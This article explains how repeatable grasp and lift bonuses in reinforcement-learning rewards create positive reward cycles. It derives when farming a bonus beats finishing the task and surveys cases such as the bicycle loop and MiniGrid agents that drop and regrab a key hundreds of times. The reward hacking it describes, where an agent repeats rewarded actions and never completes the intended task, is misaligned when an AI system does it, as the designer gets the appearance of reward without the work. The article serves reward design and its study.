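# Reward cycles from repeatable grasp and lift bonuses in robot manipulation

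## How grasp and lift bonuses are paid

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The designer writes a rule that assigns a number, the reward, to what happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to collect more reward. In robot manipulation, where an arm picks up and moves objects, designers often add bonuses for intermediate steps such as grasping and lifting. If the arm earns the grasp bonus every time it takes hold of the object, repeatedly letting go and grasping again can earn more reward than finishing the task. This loop is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of states that returns to its start with a net gain in the added reward.

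### A pick-and-place task in reinforcement-learning terms

In a simple example, an arm with a two-finger gripper must pick a cube off a table and put it in a tray. At each short time step, the controller receives the state, which includes the arm's joint angles, the gap between the fingers, and the cube's position. It responds with an action, such as a small movement of the hand and a command to open or close the fingers. Training changes the policy, which is the mapping from states to actions. After each action, the world moves to a new state and the reward function returns a number. An episode is one attempt, from a fresh start to success or a time limit.

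*Comparing Task Simplifications to Learn Closed-Loop Object Picking Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Breyer, Furrer and colleagues, 2018) describes a real example of the picking half of this task. The policy receives a compressed depth image and the gripper's opening width, and outputs five numbers: three for the hand's translation, one for its rotation and one for opening or closing the fingers. The hand moves at most 1 cm per step. An episode lasts at most 150 steps and ends early if the robot lifts any object to the target height.

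The learner does not maximise the reward of a single step. It maximises the return, the sum of all rewards in the episode with later ones scaled down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward of 10 at step 50 adds about 6.1 to the return, and the same reward at step 100 adds about 3.7. Discounting therefore favours finishing sooner, and a smaller γ strengthens this preference.

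### Why designers pay for stages

The simplest reward function for the cube task gives a reward of 10 when the cube lies in the tray and 0 at every other step. This sparse reward describes exactly what the designer wants, but an untrained policy rarely receives it because it moves more or less at random. Suppose, with invented odds, that a random policy brings the hand to the cube in one episode out of ten, and that grasping, lifting and placing each follow the previous step by luck one time in ten. Then one episode in 10,000 ends with the cube in the tray. The other 9,999 all return zero, so the algorithm has no basis for ranking them. A bonus for grasping would appear in one episode in 100.

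Even after a success, the algorithm has to work out which of the many earlier actions mattered. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch identifies this credit assignment problem as the drawback of rewarding a robot only on delivery. Grasping makes both difficulties worse because nothing later in the task can happen without it. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*, An, De Vincenti and colleagues (2025) train legged robots with arms to carry boxes, and they describe grasping as an exploratory bottleneck. They split the task into stages partly for this reason and partly because, they report, agents otherwise tend to find shortcuts such as kicking the box to its destination.

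Gradually making the task harder can be an alternative to stage bonuses. Breyer and colleagues also found sparse rewards hard to learn from, but when they started training in a small workspace with a low target height and increased both as the policy improved, it learned about as fast from the sparse reward as from a reward with intermediate bonuses. Still, bonuses are easy to write and don't require changing the task. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid heavy reward engineering in *Learning Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation Skills via Privileged Action*, but they kept the IsaacGym simulator's default reward, which has separate terms for reaching the object, lifting it, bringing it near the goal and succeeding.

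### Recognising a stage

A stage is a phase of the task, such as reached, grasped, lifted or placed, that a yes-or-no test on the current state can recognise. No sensor detects a grasp directly, so designers build the test from simpler signals. Breyer and colleagues count a grasp when the fingers stall after a command to close. Hands with more fingers allow a test on contact force. *CoorDex* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated humanoid to take a bottle off a table while walking past. Its test requires more than 1 newton on at least two fingertip sensors, including the thumb's, and an average distance of less than 10 cm between fingertips and bottle. *GOTT* (2026), on dexterous hands, requires only 0.05 newtons on the thumb and at least one other finger.

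Tests for whether an object is "lifted" usually use its height. *DexRepNet++* (2026) counts an object as lifted when it is more than 2 cm above the table. However, an object that the hand has just thrown into the air also passes a test based on height alone. *COWBOY* (2026) instead requires that the object no longer touch the table and be within 15 cm of the hand. The lift reward in *GOTT* counts height only while the grasp test holds, and it stops growing at 5 cm so that throwing the object upward earns nothing extra.

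For the cube task, the two tests might read:

```
grasped = (finger_force > 1.0 on both fingers)     # newtons
          or (close_commanded and fingers_stalled)
lifted  = cube_height > table_height + 0.02        # metres
```

The grasp and lift conditions depend only on the current state, so each can become true, then false, then true again within one episode. The reward function must specify what happens to the bonus in that case.

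### Three ways of paying

A level reward pays at every time step while a stage holds:

```
if grasped: reward += 1
if lifted:  reward += 1
```

An event bonus pays at the moment the robot enters a stage and not while it stays there. To detect an entry, the program has to compare the present with something it has stored. If it stores only the previous step, the result is a re-enterable bonus, which pays again whenever the robot leaves the stage and enters it again:

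```
if grasped and not was_grasped: reward += 5
if lifted and not was_lifted:   reward += 5
was_grasped, was_lifted = grasped, lifted
```

If it stores a flag for the rest of the episode, the bonus pays on the first entry only:

```
if grasped and not grasp_paid: reward += 5; grasp_paid = True
if lifted and not lift_paid:   reward += 5; lift_paid = True
```

The last two fragments give the same reward in any episode where the robot enters each stage at most once. Their rewards differ only when the robot leaves a stage and enters it again, whether by dropping the cube and regrasping it or by lowering it to the tabletop with the gripper closed and lifting it again. The table shows a short trajectory in which the gripper loses the cube and recovers it.

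| Step | What happens | Grasped | Lifted | Level reward | Re-enterable bonus | First-entry bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hand arrives at the cube | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Fingers close on it | yes | no | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Fingers hold it | yes | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Cube drops out | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Fingers close again | yes | no | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | Arm raises it past 2 cm | yes | yes | 2 | 5 | 5 |
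| 7 | Arm holds it there | yes | yes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | Total, undiscounted | | | 7 | 15 | 10 |

In a clean run, the arm grasps at step 2, lifts at step 4 and holds the cube up until step 7, earning 10 under each of the three schemes. Compared with this run, the drop lowers the total by 3 under the level reward, leaves it unchanged under the first-entry bonus (apart from a little discounting, because the lift comes later), and raises it by 5 under the re-enterable bonus. A learning algorithm that compares the two runs under the re-enterable bonus will therefore shift the policy towards dropping the cube.

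Published reward functions use both levels and events, and many recent ones use levels. The code printed in *FOCUS* (2026) for a cube-lifting task returns 1.0 whenever the object is above a minimum height and 0.0 otherwise. *COWBOY* adds 2.0 per step while its lift test holds. An and colleagues give 1.0 while the gripper holds a handle of the box, multiplied by a weight that can rise to 10 during training. *CoorDex* gives its "hold bottle" term a weight of 100.

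In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) train reaching, grasping and lifting as separate skills and give event bonuses of 10 for a successful grasp and 5 for a successful lift. Success ends the skill, so the robot cannot receive either bonus twice in an episode. They count a grasp only when, for two consecutive steps, both finger pads touch the cube and the cube has risen more than 5 mm. The two-step requirement would also be useful with a bonus the robot can earn repeatedly, because a force that wavers around its threshold can switch a simple contact test off and on without the fingers letting go.

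### Farming and loitering

Farming means repeating a positive reward cycle instead of, or before, finishing the task. A bonus that the robot can earn again by regrasping the cube encourages this, because holding the cube earns nothing more, while releasing and regrasping it earns another 5. If each cycle took two steps, a robot could collect a reward of 375 over 150 steps without lifting the cube. Real grippers are slower, and whether farming yields a higher return than finishing the task depends on the size of the bonus, the length of each cycle and the discount factor.

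Loitering means staying in a rewarded stage without finishing the task, with no cycle involved. The level reward causes it. A robot that opens its fingers loses the reward for every step it spends outside the stage, so it has no reason to drop the cube and pick it up again, but it does have a reason to keep holding it. In the example, a robot that holds the cube above the table receives 2 per step, or 280 before discounting if 140 steps are left. Placing the cube in the tray ends the episode and gives a reward of 10.

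Nouri and colleagues saw this behaviour when an earlier version of their lift reward rewarded absolute height. The policy hovered with the cube partway up, collecting reward at every step without completing the lift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks*, a 2017 paper on training separate skills for a robot hand, had addressed the problem years earlier. It sets the bonus for a successful lift above the total reward the agent could have collected by staying in the highest-reward state until time ran out. In the cube example, that rule would require a success reward of more than 280.

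Even a large level reward does not always lead to loitering. With the *CoorDex* weights, holding the bottle for five steps, or a twelfth of a second at 60 steps per second, earns as much reward as one success bonus of 500. Yet Li and colleagues report that their trained humanoid never stopped near the bottle. The task includes carrying the bottle, and another term, with weight 100, rewards moving it forward, so holding the bottle does not compete with progress as it does when the cube has to leave the hand.

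An agent can also farm reward without an explicit event bonus. The intermediate reward that Breyer and colleagues tested gives 1 per step while the gripper holds something, plus 1,000 times the change in the hand's height in metres. Raising an object by 5 cm therefore adds 50 to the holding reward. Lowering the object while still holding it subtracts the 50, but if the robot drops the object and lowers an empty hand, the grasp test is false and nothing is subtracted. The robot can then grasp and raise the object again for another 50. To make the agent finish quickly, Breyer and colleagues also subtracted a penalty at every step, equal to the most that a step of holding and lifting could give. No intermediate step can then give more than zero, so neither cycling nor waiting adds to the return.

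### Event rewards in early robot learning

Researchers have rewarded robots for grasping since at least 1994. Mataric's *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (1994), a technical report from MIT, includes experiments in which groups of up to four wheeled robots with grippers learned to forage by finding pucks and carrying them to a home region. A robot earned a positive reward for picking up a puck or dropping one at home, and a negative reward for dropping one anywhere else. While carrying a puck, it also gained reward for moving closer to home and lost reward for moving away. In *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, Mataric (1996) argues for this approach on the grounds that a robot has several goals, and rewarding each one separately is more straightforward than collapsing them into one.

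In fifteen-minute trials, robots rewarded only for delivery learned at most a third of the correct policy. Adding rewards for events raised this to at least half, and adding the progress terms raised it to at least two thirds. The delivery-only robots also used a different learning algorithm, Q-learning, so the extra rewards may not explain the whole difference. Balch later ran Q-learning with both kinds of reward on simulated teams of one to eight robots. Teams with intermediate rewards settled on a stable policy soonest, but they ultimately collected no more than teams in which each robot was rewarded only for its own deliveries. Balch's robots chose among six ready-made behaviours, such as "wander" and "deliver", so they were far more likely to make a first delivery by luck than an arm that must discover finger movements.

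Mataric's robots had little opportunity to exploit the pick-up reward by repeatedly grasping and dropping a puck, because she hard-wired both actions and left the robots to learn only when to search, disperse, rest or head home. The reward could be earned more than once, since a foraging robot is supposed to pick up one puck after another. A penalty for dropping a puck in the wrong place discouraged cycling, but a robot free to grasp and release at will would still have gained from each cycle if the reward exceeded the penalty.

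## When repeating a grasp pays more than finishing

A robot that releases the cube and grasps it again gains another bonus but delays the success reward, which discounting then shrinks. Repeating the grasp yields a higher return than finishing when the bonus exceeds the reward lost to the delay. For a simple task, one line of algebra gives the point where the two are equal.

### What counts as a positive reward cycle

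Take a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₖ that ends where it began, so that sₖ = s₀. Let Fᵢ be the added reward on the i-th step, meaning bonuses and penalties but not the reward for success. The sequence is a positive reward cycle if the discounted sum

C = γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … + γᵏFₖ

is greater than zero. For the cube, let s₀ be the moment just after the gripper has closed and earned its bonus. The robot opens the fingers, closes them again k steps after s₀ and earns the bonus b. The sum is then C = γᵏb, which is positive for any positive bonus. If the robot also loses an amount d for letting go on the first step, as Mataric's robots did for dropping a puck in the wrong place, then C = γᵏb − γd. A penalty as large as the bonus makes this negative.

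The state has to contain everything that affects future reward, including the program's own memory. With `was_grasped`, a regrasp returns the flag to its old value, so the cycle can repeat and earn the bonus each time. The first-entry flag `grasp_paid` stays true after the first grasp, so regrasping earns no further bonus and C is zero.

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) uses the term "one-way" for intermediate states that an agent cannot revisit within an episode. In its example without this property, badly designed intermediate rewards keep the agent at an intermediate state permanently. A grasp is not one-way, and the flag only prevents the bonus from being given again. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which trajectories are preferred. For example, an arm that could push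 the cube into a low tray might receive more reward by grasping it, even if pushing were faster.

The calculation below assumes only that finishing is worth as much after the loop as before it, and that the robot can repeat the loop. The cube doesn't need to return to exactly the same spot, which a real cube never does.

### The bicycle and the soccer player

The best-known cycle of this kind involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They acknowledge that their reward function rewarded this, in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016)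 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On each lap, the bicycle earns reward for approaching the goal for about half the distance, then moves away for the other half without penalty.

Later accounts change the details. *ELLA* (2021), a paper on training agents with language instructions, has the agent circle the goal instead of the starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a reward for balancing, with the agent circling to avoid a risky turn towards the goal. That reward would cause a different failure, loitering, in which the circles would be incidental because the agent could collect the reward just as well on a straight road.

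Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Every move gives a reward of −1, moves towards the goal add 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. One step forward and one step back therefore give a total of 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent can always add 1 to its return by making another such trip before it finishes, so there is no best time to finish. With discounting, going straight to the goal is better than repeating the trip whenever the discount factor γ is below about 0.995.

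*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the paper that Klassen's slides present, describes a soccer case alongside the bicycle case. The soccer agent received a reward for touching the ball and kept touching it. The Brown slides give the same explanation, that the accumulated reward for touches outweighs the reward for scoring. This loop is much shorter than a lap on a bicycle because a player can touch the ball again almost at once.

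The soccer story is harder to check against an original. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes a simulated soccer team from the same period, but it reports no player stuck at the ball, and the team may not be the one in the story. Andre and Teller also used genetic programming, which breeds programs by selection and recombination, instead of reinforcement learning. Their scoring does show how to keep such a loop from scoring more than a goal. Each kind of success counts for more than all the lesser kinds combined, and all of a player's kicks in a game add up to at most a hundredth of a point, while a goal is worth a full point.

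Ng and colleagues trace such failures to added rewards that are not differences in potential, where potential is a number assigned to each state. Their remedy, potential-based shaping, adds only such differences, so no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the added reward (Wiewiora, 2003).

### Deriving the profit condition

Suppose the robot has just grasped the cube and collected the bonus. Success ends the episode, and nothing else does. The robot can go on to finish, which has a discounted value of V. Or it can release the cube and regrasp it, which takes k steps and earns b, and then finish. After the regrasp it is back where it started, so finishing is again worth V, now k steps later. The second plan is worth γᵏ(b + V), and it is better when

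γᵏ(b + V) > V, which rearranges to b > V(1 − γᵏ)/γᵏ.

The right-hand side is the threshold. It works like the interest on a payment of V postponed by k steps, where (1 − γᵏ)/γᵏ is the interest rate over those k steps.

As a running example, let the grasp bonus be 1 and the success reward 10, with no lift bonus yet. Success comes 20 steps after the grasp, and releasing and regrasping takes 10 steps. At γ = 0.99, V is 10 × 0.99²⁰ = 8.18 and the interest rate is 10.6 percent, so the threshold is 0.86. The grasp bonus exceeds this, so the agent farms it. At γ = 0.95, V falls to 3.58, but the interest rate rises to 67 percent, which raises the threshold to 2.40, and the agent finishes the task instead.

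If one extra cycle pays, so does the next, because the robot faces the same choice with the same numbers. Cycling forever is worth W = γᵏb/(1 − γᵏ), and a plan of m cycles followed by success is worth

γᵐᵏV + (1 − γᵐᵏ)W.

This is a weighted average of V and W, and each further cycle moves it closer to W.

| Cycles before finishing | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.18 | 3.58 |
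| 1 | 8.30 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 8.41 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 8.68 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 8.99 | 1.50 |
| Never finishes | 9.46 | 1.49 |

At γ = 0.99, the first extra cycle adds only 0.12, but the best policy never puts the cube in the tray. Exceeding the threshold even slightly changes the best policy from always finishing the task to never finishing it.

The same reasoning applies to loops with several rewards. Repeating a loop with net gain C beats finishing when C > (1 − γᵏ)V. If finishing has a positive value, only a positive reward cycle can meet this condition, but many positive cycles do not.

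### What moves the threshold

If the success reward is S and arrives n steps after the grasp, then V = γⁿS and the threshold becomes Sγⁿ⁻ᵏ(1 − γᵏ), which is proportional to S. In the running example at γ = 0.99, increasing S from 10 to 12 raises the threshold to 1.04, just enough to make finishing the better choice.

A difficult final stage has the opposite effect. Suppose the robot places the cube successfully one time in ten, and a failed attempt ends the episode with no reward. A success reward of 100 is then worth the same on average as a guaranteed reward of 10, so the threshold returns to 0.86.

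This matters most early in training, when the learner compares the bonus with what its current policy can achieve. If one grasp in a hundred leads to success, the threshold at γ = 0.95 is about 0.02 instead of 2.40. A bonus of 1 is far above that, even though a skilled robot would get more reward by finishing. A policy that starts repeating grasps for the bonus this early also gets little practice at placing the cube, which could keep V low for the rest of training.

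Lowering the discount factor helps only up to a point. In the running example, farming yields a higher return than finishing when γ is above about 0.988, but also when γ is below about 0.804. At such low values, the success reward, 20 steps away, is discounted so heavily that a small bonus 10 steps away is worth more. The threshold bonus, above which farming yields more, peaks at 2.5 near γ = 0.93, so a bonus above 2.5 favors farming at every discount factor. The grasp bonus in the earlier code is 5, twice that peak.

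Cycling also carries a risk that the formula leaves out. If a fraction q of regrasps lose the cube for good, say by knocking it off the table, one more cycle is worth (1 − q)γᵏ(b + V). At γ = 0.99, cycling loses its advantage once q exceeds about 1.5 percent. A clumsy gripper may therefore finish the task under a reward that would lead a reliable one to keep regrasping, so the problem could appear as the gripper's skill improves.

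Adding a lift bonus raises the value of finishing, because the robot collects the bonus on the way to the tray, but it also creates a loop with more reward. Suppose the robot earns 1 for lifting the cube five steps after the grasp, then drops the cube and regrasps it 15 steps after the first grasp. At γ = 0.99, finishing is now worth 9.13 and repeating the grasp-lift-drop loop forever is worth 12.94, so the robot loses more by finishing than it did with the grasp bonus alone.

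### Thresholds that a small movement can cross

The loop's length depends partly on the arm and partly on the test that detects the stage. The table gives the bonus above which farming yields a higher return than finishing in the running example, with V fixed and only the loop length changed.

| Steps per cycle (k) | Threshold at γ = 0.99 | Threshold at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
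| 5 | 0.42 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 2.40 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 6.42 |

With a bonus of 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the robot keeps repeating the grasp instead of finishing the task if each loop takes 11 steps or fewer. At γ = 0.95, it does so only if each loop takes four steps or fewer.

Lift tests can easily allow a loop that short. With the 2 cm test from the earlier code, a robot holding the cube at 2.1 cm can lower it to 1.9 cm and raise it again in two steps, without opening its fingers or risking a drop. To an observer, this would look like a slight tremor. Suppose the robot is 15 steps from success and receives 1 each time the cube rises past the threshold. At γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 8.60 and repeating this motion forever is worth 49.3. At γ = 0.95, the values are 4.63 and 9.26, so the discount factor that prevented the grasp loop does not prevent this one.

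A grasp test based on contact force has the same weakness, because the fingers can relax slightly and squeeze again without releasing the cube. Nouri and colleagues require two steps of contact, but this does little to prevent deliberate farming of the bonus. It lengthens the shortest loop only from two steps to three and raises the threshold at γ = 0.99 from 0.17 to 0.25.

A larger gap between leaving a stage and re-entering it helps more. The program could pay the lift bonus when the cube rises past 6 cm and refuse to pay it again until the cube has touched the table:

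```
if cube_on_table: lift_ready = True
if lift_ready and cube_height > table_height + 0.06:
    reward += 1
    lift_ready = False
```

If the hand moves at most 1 cm per step, as in the experiments by Breyer and colleagues, lowering and raising the cube takes at least 12 steps. For a robot 15 steps from success, the threshold at γ = 0.99 is 1.10, so a bonus of 1 no longer makes the loop worthwhile. An arm that moves 2 cm per step completes the loop in six steps, which lowers the threshold to 0.53 and makes the loop worthwhile again with the same bonus.

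Darwin United's kick score had a similar condition. In a longer account of the team, Andre and Teller explain that a kick improved the score only if the player saw the ball roll just out of kicking range. Small taps earned nothing, and the player had to chase the ball before kicking again.

### Drops, better grips and brief farming

A robot that drops the cube by accident and picks it up again goes through the same states and receives the same reward as one that drops it to collect the bonus again. Regrasping is correct once the cube is on the table, and the bonus may help the robot learn to do it. But the bonus also favours a looser grip. In the earlier trajectory, at γ = 0.99, a drop followed by a regrasp is worth 8.30, while keeping hold is worth 8.18.

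Below the threshold, the robot does better to keep hold of the cube, but the repeatable bonus still weakens its incentive to do so. At γ = 0.95, a drop reduces the return from 3.58 to 2.75, a loss of 0.84 when calculated from unrounded returns. Without the second bonus, the loss would be 1.44, so the bonus removes about 40 percent of the incentive. A designer who checks only for endless loops would miss this, because the robot still finishes the task but drops the cube more often than it should.

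Letting go is sometimes sensible, for example when a robot has caught the cube by one corner and needs a firmer hold before lifting it. Such a regrasp ends in a better state than the one it started from, so it is not a cycle. Suppose the current grip leads to success 60 percent of the time, and a failure earns nothing. At γ = 0.99, with no bonus for the new grasp, a ten-step regrasp is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success above 66 percent. With a bonus of 1, it is worthwhile if the new chance is above 54 percent, so the robot would give up a good grip for a slightly worse one. Penalising every release enough to prevent this could also prevent helpful regrasps.

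A robot may also regrasp the cube three times and then place it in the tray. This is never the best plan in the running example, because the return either rises with every cycle or falls with every cycle. If a fully trained agent does this, something must differ from the example. There may be a time limit, in which case the agent can collect grasp bonuses until it has just enough time left to finish. Each cycle may also change the situation, for instance by leaving the cube a little nearer the tray, which makes finishing more valuable. In a partly trained agent, a few repeated grasps may just be exploration or poor control. To tell these explanations apart, a designer can remove the bonus for repeated grasps, retrain the agent and see whether the extra grasps disappear.

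## What trained agents have done

The profit condition describes the best policy, but training may never reach it, so an agent can miss a loop that would increase its return or settle into one that wouldn't. The most direct evidence comes from *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), a preprint on agents that pick up a key in a simple grid world. Some agents received a bonus for every pick-up, and Metoyer counted how often they dropped the key and picked it up again. A limited search of the robotics literature found no such count for a robot arm.

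### Dropping and regrabbing a key

The experiments use MiniGrid, a collection of small puzzles on a grid. In the DoorKey-8x8 puzzle, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal cell within 640 steps. It sees a 7 × 7 block of cells and has seven actions, including "pick up", "drop" and "done", which does nothing. Success at step t earns 1 − 0.9t/640. On 200 sampled layouts, the shortest solution took between 9 and 26 steps, so an agent that takes the shortest route earns at least 0.96.

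Grasping here is much simpler than it is with a gripper. Picking up the key always works if it is in the cell ahead, and dropping it puts it back in the cell ahead if that cell is empty, so a complete cycle takes two steps.

Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected. Each agent trained for two million steps at γ = 0.99, and most settings had 20 agents that differed only in their random seed. An agent counted as solving the puzzle if it succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes over the last tenth of training. An agent that didn't solve it counted as farming if it made more than five rewarded repeats per episode, whether pick-ups or door movements.

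In one setting, every pick-up earned the same fixed bonus, no matter how many came before it. All 20 agents exploited this by repeating the pick-up. They averaged about 297 pick-ups per episode, which at two steps each would take up about 594 of the 640 steps, and collected about 77 in bonuses, or roughly a quarter of a point per pick-up. The profit condition predicts this behavior. Once the agent holds the key, finishing is worth perhaps 2, including smaller bonuses for the door and for new views on the way, while cycling forever is worth about 12. The bonus per pick-up is also well above the threshold for a two-step loop, which is about 0.04.

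When each event earned its bonus only once per episode, all 20 agents solved the puzzle. Metoyer also switched off a step called advantage normalisation for the repeatable bonus but left it on for the one-time bonus, so the two settings differ in more than whether the bonus repeats. The repeated bonuses are still the likelier cause of the farming, because all 100 agents trained without normalisation solved DoorKey under another reward that also included bonuses for pick-ups.

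### A capped reward that agents still farmed

That other reward is the main subject of the preprint, and its total has a ceiling. The agent has three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount g per step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, a pick-up empties the second, and opening or closing a door empties the third. The reward is the fall in the sum of the squared needs:

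```
D      = explore² + grasp² + open²
reward = D(before the step) − D(after the step)
```

The agent therefore loses reward as its needs grow and regains it when it relieves them. Since the gains and losses cancel over an episode, the total reward cannot exceed the starting value of D, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

Suppose the agent has just picked up the key, so its grasp need is 0. At g = 1/40, the need rises back to 0.5 over 20 steps, and the agent loses a total of 0.25. Picking up the key again then regains that 0.25. The regrasp appears to give a net gain only if the learner leaves out the small losses before it.

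Many agents farmed this reward all the same, and more of them did so when the needs grew faster.

| Growth per step (g) | Steps to fill an empty need | Agents that farmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/640 | 640 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/80 | 80 | 0 of 10 |
| 1/60 | 60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 40 | 9 of 20, in each of two rounds |
| 1/30 | 30 | 18 of 20 |
| 1/20 | 20 | 9 of 10 |

Farming was a poor choice at every one of these rates. An episode without success can return at most 0.75. Metoyer replayed solutions on the 200 sampled layouts to measure what success returns. The shortest route returned at least 1.19 on every layout at g = 1/40, and at least 0.99 at 1/30. At 1/20 it returned 0.75 or less on 35 layouts, but adding one drop and regrab raised the lowest return to 0.97. The best solution found at that rate included a regrab on 199 of the 200 layouts. The calculation therefore shows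 that solving beats not solving at 1/20, but it doesn't rule out that an ideal agent would regrab the key.

The nine farming agents trained at 1/20 did far worse than the ceiling. Their mean discounted return on the same layouts was −0.94, and the best of their unsuccessful episodes returned −0.54. The agents kept the grasp need low while the other two needs stayed close to 1.

In the second round, at g = 1/40, 11 agents solved the puzzle and nine farmed. All 20 had the same reward function and training settings, so which policy an agent learned depended on chance events during training.

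A learner can therefore fall into a cycle even when the optimal policy under its reward has no profitable cycles. The profit condition checks only the best policy, so it detects profitable loops like the one under the fixed bonus. It does not rule out loops that appear profitable only while the agent is half-trained.

The preprint's largest experiment shows the same gap between the best policy and trained agents, but without a cycle of world states. Metoyer made the "done" action reset all three needs to zero. The best policy found uses the reset once or twice and then solves the puzzle as before. Only 2 of 80 trained agents solved DoorKey with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Most of the 80 agents with the reset hardly learned anything and kept acting almost at random. At g = 1/160, with normalisation on, a penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success in all 20 agents,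 but a penalty of 0.01 left only 3 of 20 succeeding.

### What made farming more or less common

PPO updates the policy using the advantage of each action, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy usually does in that state. Advantage normalisation rescales these estimates within each small batch of data to have the same spread. When the actions in a batch turn out about equally well, the small differences between them therefore change the policy as much as large differences would in another batch.

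Agents did not farm the capped reward without normalisation. At g = 1/40, 27 of 60 agents farmed it with normalisation and none of 60 did without it, across runs with the reward multiplied by 0.5, 1 or 2. Metoyer had not expected this result and predicted it would recur before testing it again in the next round. In that round, 9 of 20 agents farmed the reward with normalisation and none did without it.

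Switching off normalisation is not a general remedy. The agents that made 297 pick-ups per episode were trained without it, and the loop did increase their total reward. Normalisation also helps agents learn from rare successes. When trained on the task reward alone, 11 of 20 agents solved DoorKey with normalisation and none of 20 did without it. Metoyer advises against turning it off. Perhaps normalisation magnifies the small rewards for relief in batches that contain no success, but the experiments don't test this explanation for farming.

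Results also depended on the puzzle. In KeyCorridorS3R1, where the agent uses a key to unlock a door and then picks up a ball, agents repeatedly picked up objects early in training. With normalisation on, the median peak was 8 pick-ups per episode at g = 1/160, 12 at 1/40 and 28 at 1/20, while agents with only the task reward peaked at about 6. By the end of training, the median had fallen to between 1.0 and 1.7, and every agent solved the puzzle. The early phase could not be seen in the finished policies, but a designer who stopped training during it might have concluded that the reward was broken.

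KeyCorridor was the easier puzzle, which suggests that agents stop farming once they find the goal often enough. Metoyer tested a version of this idea in DoorKey by starting agents in the room with the goal early in training. If agents farm because they have not yet found the goal, this should have prevented most of the farming. Ten of 20 agents farmed anyway, compared with nine of 20 without the head start.

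Metoyer also tried to predict farming with a formula. It multiplies the size of the reward by the discounted relief that a drop-and-regrab loop saves compared with picking up the key once. Like the profit condition, it needs only the reward and the discount factor, with no information about the learner. It failed in both directions:

- Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 cut the index from 0.764 to 0.281, which implied at most two farming agents out of ten. Seven farmed, as many as before.
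- At g = 1/80, raising the reward's multiplier brought the index back to 0.764, which implied between two and eight. None farmed.

Only the comparison that varied the growth rate by itself matched the prediction. In the earlier cube example, the same reduction in γ made farming worse than finishing. In DoorKey, farming was already worse than finishing at γ = 0.99, so lowering γ could not cause that switch.

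### Telling farming from failure to learn

A count of repeated pick-ups can mislead, because an agent that has learned nothing also picks up and drops the key. Agents with only the task reward and no normalisation had no bonus to farm, yet they made a median of 5.69 pick-ups per episode, above the limit of five. The labelling rule therefore produced false positives. In an early version of the pay-once setting, it labelled all ten agents as farming, although replays showed them prolonging their episodes without repeating anything. Later, it also labelled agents as farming in runs where pick-ups earned nothing. Metoyer then restricted the label to settings that reward repeats.

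The 297 pick-ups under the fixed bonus are far more than this error could produce. The evidence for the capped reward is less direct. Replays of the farming agents at g = 1/20 show 137 to 184 attempted pick-ups per episode, and picking up and dropping made up 48 to 63 percent of all actions, compared with 29 percent for random choice among seven actions. However, the replays count attempts, some of which may have failed. At g = 1/40, the nine farming agents in the second round chose the useless "done" action on at most 1.3 percent of steps, compared with 14 percent for random choice, so they had learned to favour some actions over others.

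Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the later rounds and reports all of them, including the 9 of 23 hypotheses that failed. The times when the predictions were fixed are self-reported. The code that detected events also had faults. For example, it failed to detect door movements in the first episode of each parallel copy of the puzzle. The work is by one author and covers one learning algorithm and two grid puzzles, in which agents didn't have to close fingers around objects and keys never slipped.

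### Plates and soups in Overcooked

Researchers who study cooperation often use Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup in a shared grid kitchen. Its bonuses resemble those for grasping. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) gives a reward of 20 for each delivery, plus bonuses of 3 for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a plate and 5 for picking up a ready soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses the same bonuses for plates and soups.

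Only the plate bonus can be collected repeatedly in a short loop. An ingredient stays in the pot, and every soup has to cook before an agent can lift it out, but an agent can take a plate, put it on a counter and take another. If each plate earned 3, seven plates would earn more than a delivery. Unlike success in the cube task, a delivery doesn't end the episode, so the two strategies should be compared by reward per step. With invented timings, a three-ingredient soup that takes 40 steps earns 37 with all its bonuses, or 0.93 per step. That is more than a four-step plate loop earns per step (0.75) but less than a three-step loop does (1).

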